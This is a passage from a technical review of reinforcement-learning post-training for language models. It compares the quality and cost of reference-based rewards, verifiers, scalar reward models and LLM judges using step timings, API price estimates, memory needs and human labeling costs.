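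In most of these experiments, a small policy was trained with references from a much stronger model, so becoming more like the reference was usually an improvement. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to supply references. People could write them, or the model could write them itself with more time and tools, but the experiments with small policies don't show whether either would work. The Llama chat model's loss of instruction-following skill suggests that a reference-based reward can make a capable model worse.

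A scalar reward model may not have the same ceiling, because recognizing a better answer can be easier than writing one. But stronger policies can find its errors sooner. Comparisons at 3 to 8 billion parameters can't show which of these problems becomes more serious at larger sizes.

### How developers combine rewards

Developers of large models can use more than one reward. Yin and colleagues note that production pipelines often combine verifiers with reward models, citing the 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as examples. This fits their own results, in which mixing mathematics with chat kept most of the gains in both areas. It also fits Jiang and colleagues' mixed run, which combined a verifier for mathematics with keyword and style checks for open-ended prompts.

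The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model. Every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data had a clear check that a program could carry out, so the developers used only those checks to avoid training a reward model whose noise could dominate the updates. Because these tasks had checkable answers, the choice is not evidence against reward models for essays or advice.

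Developers can also combine several rewards on the same response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes training on about 13,000 prompts with a rubric score, an overall grade and checks written as code, all without reference answers. Combining all three gave the highest and most stable IFEval scores during training, and adding the code checks improved on the two model-based scores alone. But IFEval also consists of checks that a program can run, so it was the benchmark most likely to show a gain from adding them. A different test would be needed to show whether the code checks also improved the writing.

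## What each kind of reward costs

Scoring took up only a small part of the training time in most of the measured runs, which weakens one of the main arguments for reference-based rewards, their low cost. Jiang and colleagues shortened a training step by 7% by replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with keyword and style checks, which cost about $21 to prepare. A developer who trains only once on those prompts would probably spend more on preparing the checks than the faster training saves. Scoring becomes a major expense when a judge writes out its reasoning for every response, and so does preparation when people have to label or write the data.

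### Time per training step

Jiang and colleagues timed six rewards on eight A800 GPUs with a 3-billion-parameter policy. Random rewards take almost no time to compute, so the first row shows how long everything except scoring takes. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Extra seconds | Extra GPU-hours per pass over 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 121.56 | – | – |
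| BLEU | 122.38 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Keyword and style checks (RLVRR) | 122.42 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| Rubric judge, called through an API | 128.92 | 7.36 | 1.3 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 129.38 | 7.82 | 1.4 |
| Scalar reward model, 8B | 131.62 | 10.06 | 1.7 |

The last column assumes that each step uses 128 prompts, which makes 78 steps. The paper gives a batch size of 128 but doesn't specify whether that means prompts or responses. If it means responses, with eight per prompt, there would be 625 steps and the GPU-hours would be eight times as high.

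The first reading is more likely. Yin and colleagues took 156 to 204 seconds per step of 1,024 responses, using eight newer GPUs, a slightly larger policy and three times the length limit. If the 122 seconds covered only 128 responses, Jiang and colleagues' training would have been about five times slower per response, despite the smaller policy and shorter answers. On the first reading, the whole RLVRR run took about 21 GPU-hours, close to the 20 to 27 that Yin and colleagues report for each of their runs.

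The reward model may not account for all 10 extra seconds. The times cover the whole step, and the policy trained with the reward model kept writing longer responses, which take longer to generate. Chang and colleagues measured 0.039 seconds for an older 8-billion-parameter reward model to score one response. At that speed, eight GPUs would score 1,024 responses in about 5 seconds, or less if each GPU processed several at once. This is only a rough check because their GPU was a different type.

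### Preparing the references and checks

The $21.36 is Jiang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o-mini, at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written:

| Task | Calls | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two additional references per prompt | 20,000 | 170 | 652 | $8.33 |
| Key points | 10,000 | 202 | 234 | $1.71 |
| Keywords from three references | 30,000 | 1,156 | 103 | $7.06 |
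| Style functions | 10,000 | 853 | 497 | $4.26 |

The estimate leaves out the first reference for each prompt, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. At the same price per reference, these would add $4.17 and bring the total to about $25.50. The estimate also leaves out prompts that the quality filter discarded. The paper describes the filtering before the random selection of 10,000 prompts, so the researchers may have prepared checks for many more prompts than they used, which could have made the actual bill considerably higher.

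Using one reference per prompt lowers the estimate to $8.32, because the developer no longer needs the additional references or two-thirds of the keyword calls. In Jiang and colleagues' test, this version scored only 0.4 points lower on the benchmark average.

Using an open model avoids API fees. Jiang and colleagues suggest Llama3-70B-Instruct, which they say runs on two RTX 3090 graphics cards and could run on less hardware with low-bit compression. But the uncompressed model takes about 140 GB of memory and the two cards have 48 GB between them, so it needs compression even to fit on both cards.

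At about 0.04 cents per reference, the 100,000 answers needed for fine-tuning on ten times as much data cost $42, only $16 more than the references and checks for 10,000 prompts. Needing fewer references therefore saves very little when a cheap model writes them, though the saving would be much larger if people wrote them.

### When the checks save money

A training step with RLVRR is 9.2 seconds shorter than one with the reward model. Over one pass through the data, this saves 1.6 GPU-hours if batch size is measured in prompts, or 13 if it is measured in responses. The saving covers the $21.36 preparation cost if a GPU-hour costs at least $13.37 in the first case or $1.67 in the second.

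At lower prices, a developer can still recover the cost by using the checks again. The GPU prices in this table are examples:

| Price of a GPU-hour | Saved per pass, if the batch counts prompts | Passes needed to recover $21.36 | Saved per pass, if it counts responses | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.60 | 14 | $12.78 | 2 |
| $2 | $3.19 | 7 | $25.56 | 1 |
| $4 | $6.39 | 4 | $51.11 | 1 |

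Using more prompts doesn't help, because the preparation cost and the saving both grow in proportion. What matters is how many responses the policy writes to each prompt. The checks pay for themselves after

$$N = \frac{c}{t\,p}$$

responses per prompt, where $c$ is the preparation cost per prompt, $t$ the GPU time saved per response and $p$ the price of that time. If the batch counts prompts, $c$ is $0.0021 and $t$ is 0.072 GPU-seconds. At $2 per GPU-hour, $N$ is about 53. One of Jiang and colleagues' runs sampled eight responses per prompt.

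These responses can come from different runs. Jiang and colleagues trained five starting models with RLVRR and averaged three runs for each result, which makes 15 passes before any ablations. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, a project of that size would just recover the preparation cost. The saving should stay about the same in absolute terms with a larger policy, since the reward model would still process the same number of responses of similar length. It would be a smaller share of the step, because generating responses and updating the policy would take longer.

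A free, ready-made reward model is therefore probably at least as cheap as extracted checks for one or a few runs. Extracted checks save money when a developer trains on the same prompts many times. They may also be cheaper when no existing reward model suits the task, because the developer would otherwise have to collect preference data.

### The judge's API bill

The rubric judge added only about 7 seconds to a step because GPT-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's computers. That timing doesn't include the price of the calls. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens per response, including the prompt and rubric, and writes 100, judging 80,000 responses once would cost about $17 at the prices above. Checking ten criteria, each in a separate call of the same size, would cost about $170.

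So one pass with the cheaper form of judging costs a little less than preparing the checks for RLVRR. But judging has to be paid for again on every pass, while the checks can be reused.

A judge that generates more tokens costs more and takes more computing time. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges that generated about 43 tokens of reasoning, about 200, or about 980. The table estimates the judge's share of all generated tokens, counting only its reasoning and the policy's response. The last column gives the cost of 80,000 calls at GPT-4o-mini's prices, again with 1,000 input tokens per call.

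| Judge's reasoning | Judge's share with 500-token responses | Judge's share with 2,000-token responses | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 8% | 2% | $14 |
| 200 tokens | 29% | 9% | $22 |
| 980 tokens | 66% | 33% | $59 |

If the judge and policy are about the same size, these shares roughly show how the generation work divides between them. A scalar reward model takes much less computing time to run because it only processes existing text and doesn't generate any. A language model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it must generate new tokens one at a time.

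Longer responses therefore reduce a reasoning judge's share of the total work, even though the total increases. With a scalar reward model, scoring and generation both take longer, so its share changes less.

### Reasoning judges on their own machines

Liu and colleagues hosted their judges themselves. They used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy and another four to run the reasoning judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, which comes to 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge.

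That is roughly 300 times as much as one of Yin and colleagues' runs. There were 20 times as many steps, and each step cost about 16 times as much. The batches may also have been larger, because Liu and colleagues' batch size of 1,024 could mean 1,024 prompts with eight responses each. The judge's share of the machines is therefore a better guide than the total, though it would be smaller in a setup that reserved fewer GPUs for scoring.

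Training the judges also took a lot of compute. One pass over the 164,000 graded examples took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, or about 80 GPU-hours. Reasoning judges needed two or three passes to learn the gold evaluator's reasoning, or 160 to 240 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning that followed took 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs, and the best judges emerged after 100 to 200 steps, which added 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. Answer-only judges needed one or two passes and no reinforcement learning, for a total of 80 to 160 GPU-hours.

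The reinforcement learning mainly corrected the judge's badly formatted output. For a single policy run, skipping this training and rerunning the judge whenever its output is malformed might take less compute, although some malformed outputs ran on without stopping and would waste more time than an ordinary call.

Pairwise judging took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as pointwise judging. At that speed, a full run of 1,200 steps would have taken 30 days, and they did not attempt larger experiments of this kind.

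The ranking method of Wang and colleagues also relies on pairwise comparisons. Their reinforcement-learning data had 7,500 prompts, and the policy wrote eight responses to each:

| Method | Scorer calls per prompt | Calls per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 60,000 |
| Judge's probability | 8 | 60,000 |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 210,000 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | 480,000 |
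| Wins within the group, eight votes each | 224 | 1,680,000 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 512 | 3,840,000 |

Preparing the anchors takes extra compute because a fixed model has to write eight of them per prompt. That is as many responses as the policy writes in a pass, but later passes can reuse the anchors.

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, eight votes per comparison improved the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only 1.3 to 1.9 points when the policy reasoned before answering, and changed it by less than half a point when it didn't. Adding anchors helped at first, but the gains leveled off or slightly reversed at 256. With 256 anchors, each prompt would need 2,048 comparisons even without voting. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better with few or no anchors and no voting.

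### Why faster scoring may save little

Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The figure comes from scoring one response at a time:

| Scorer | Seconds per response | Time for 40,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, SacreBLEU program | 0.0008 | 32 seconds |
| BLEU, Hugging Face program | 0.0048 | 3 minutes |
| Reward model, 8B | 0.0393 | 26 minutes |
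| Reward model, 27B | 0.0732 | 49 minutes |

They used the slower Hugging Face program in training, where the speedup was only about eightfold. Scoring was already a short part of training: a full BLEU run scored 40,000 responses, so even the faster program would have saved at most 26 minutes on their single GPU.

Selecting hard prompts for BLEU added work before training, because the untrained policy had to answer all 50,000 prompts in the pool. It wrote fewer responses in training (40,000), although selection didn't require any weight updates. The pool already had reference answers, but writing 50,000 new ones at the price of Jiang and colleagues' references would have cost about $21, compared with $2 for the 5,000 used in training. Using random prompts instead gave clearly worse results with BLEU.

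Yin and colleagues provide another direct comparison, because two of their runs used the same mathematics prompts in the same order. The run with the rule-based verifier took 2.6 hours on eight GPUs, and the run with the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 3.0 hours, an increase of 15%, or about 3 GPU-hours. Training on chat with the same reward model took 3.3 hours.

The slowest run, at 3.4 hours, used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on web questions. A smaller scorer doesn't guarantee a faster run, because run time also depends on the prompts and the length of the responses. The amount of training can affect total compute far more than either. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same web verifier, took about 1,500 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as much as the chat run.

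### Memory and waiting time

A scalar reward model has to stay in GPU memory during training, or the program has to reload it at each step. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 GB. BLEU and the keyword checks run on CPUs, and RLPR uses the policy itself, so none of them needs a second model on the GPUs.

The reward model's 16 GB is small compared with the memory needed to train the policy. With a standard optimizer, each trainable parameter takes about 16 bytes, so a 4-billion-parameter policy needs 64 GB across the GPUs, plus space for intermediate results. PPO's second network, which started as a copy of the same base model in Yin and colleagues' runs, would need roughly another 64 GB. Switching from PPO to GRPO, which doesn't use this network, could therefore free more memory than removing the reward model.

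A smaller reward model is another option. Yin and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters, which needs about 6 GB, and got similar Arena-Hard scores but a lower AlpacaEval 2 score.

For reasoning judges, speed is the bigger problem. An 8-billion-parameter judge fits on one GPU, but Liu and colleagues used 32 for their judges because each judge had to write so much text.

Asynchronous scoring can reduce some of the delay. Suppose the policy takes 80 seconds to write a batch of responses, the scorer takes 10 and the update takes 30. If each stage waits for the previous one to finish, the step takes 120 seconds. But the scorer can start on the short responses while the policy is still writing the longer ones. Most of the scoring then overlaps with the writing, and the step takes little more than 110 seconds.

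A slow judge needs more overlap than this. The policy can start writing the next batch while the judge is still scoring the last one, but some responses will then come from a slightly outdated policy, which can make training less stable. Overlap reduces the waiting but not the amount of text the judge writes, so an API bill stays the same. A developer who runs the judge on separate machines saves money only if those machines would otherwise have sat idle.

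Running a trained policy doesn't require the reward model or the references, but the choice of reward can still affect running costs if it leads to longer answers, as the reward model did in Jiang and colleagues' runs. If the policy answers millions of requests, the extra text could soon cost more than any saving on scoring during training.

### Data from people

Human labeling can cost far more than any of the API bills above. HelpSteer3, the preference dataset that Wang and colleagues used for their reward models, has 40,500 examples with human preferences and written feedback. At an assumed 50 cents per example, labeling them would cost about $20,000, nearly a thousand times as much as the checks for RLVRR. The real cost could easily be higher, because the annotators also explained their choices.

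Training a reward model on these data takes little compute by comparison. Liu and colleagues used 80 GPU-hours for one pass over 164,000 examples. At that rate, a pass over 40,500 would take about 20 GPU-hours, or perhaps 40 if each example contains two responses. This is about as much as one of the smaller policy runs.

Developers rarely have to pay for labels, since they can download a finished reward model or an existing dataset. But they do have to pay when they need a model for an unusual field, such as a medical specialty, where few people are qualified to compare answers.

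Reference answers would be expensive in such a field too. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that good references for complex open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgments. An expert can often choose between two answers faster than they can write one. If an expert took 20 minutes per answer and earned $60 an hour, references for 10,000 prompts would cost $200,000.

The price advantage of reference-based rewards therefore depends on having a model that can write good references cheaply. If people have to write them, they must write one for every new training prompt, whereas the labels used to train a reward model remain useful for new prompts.
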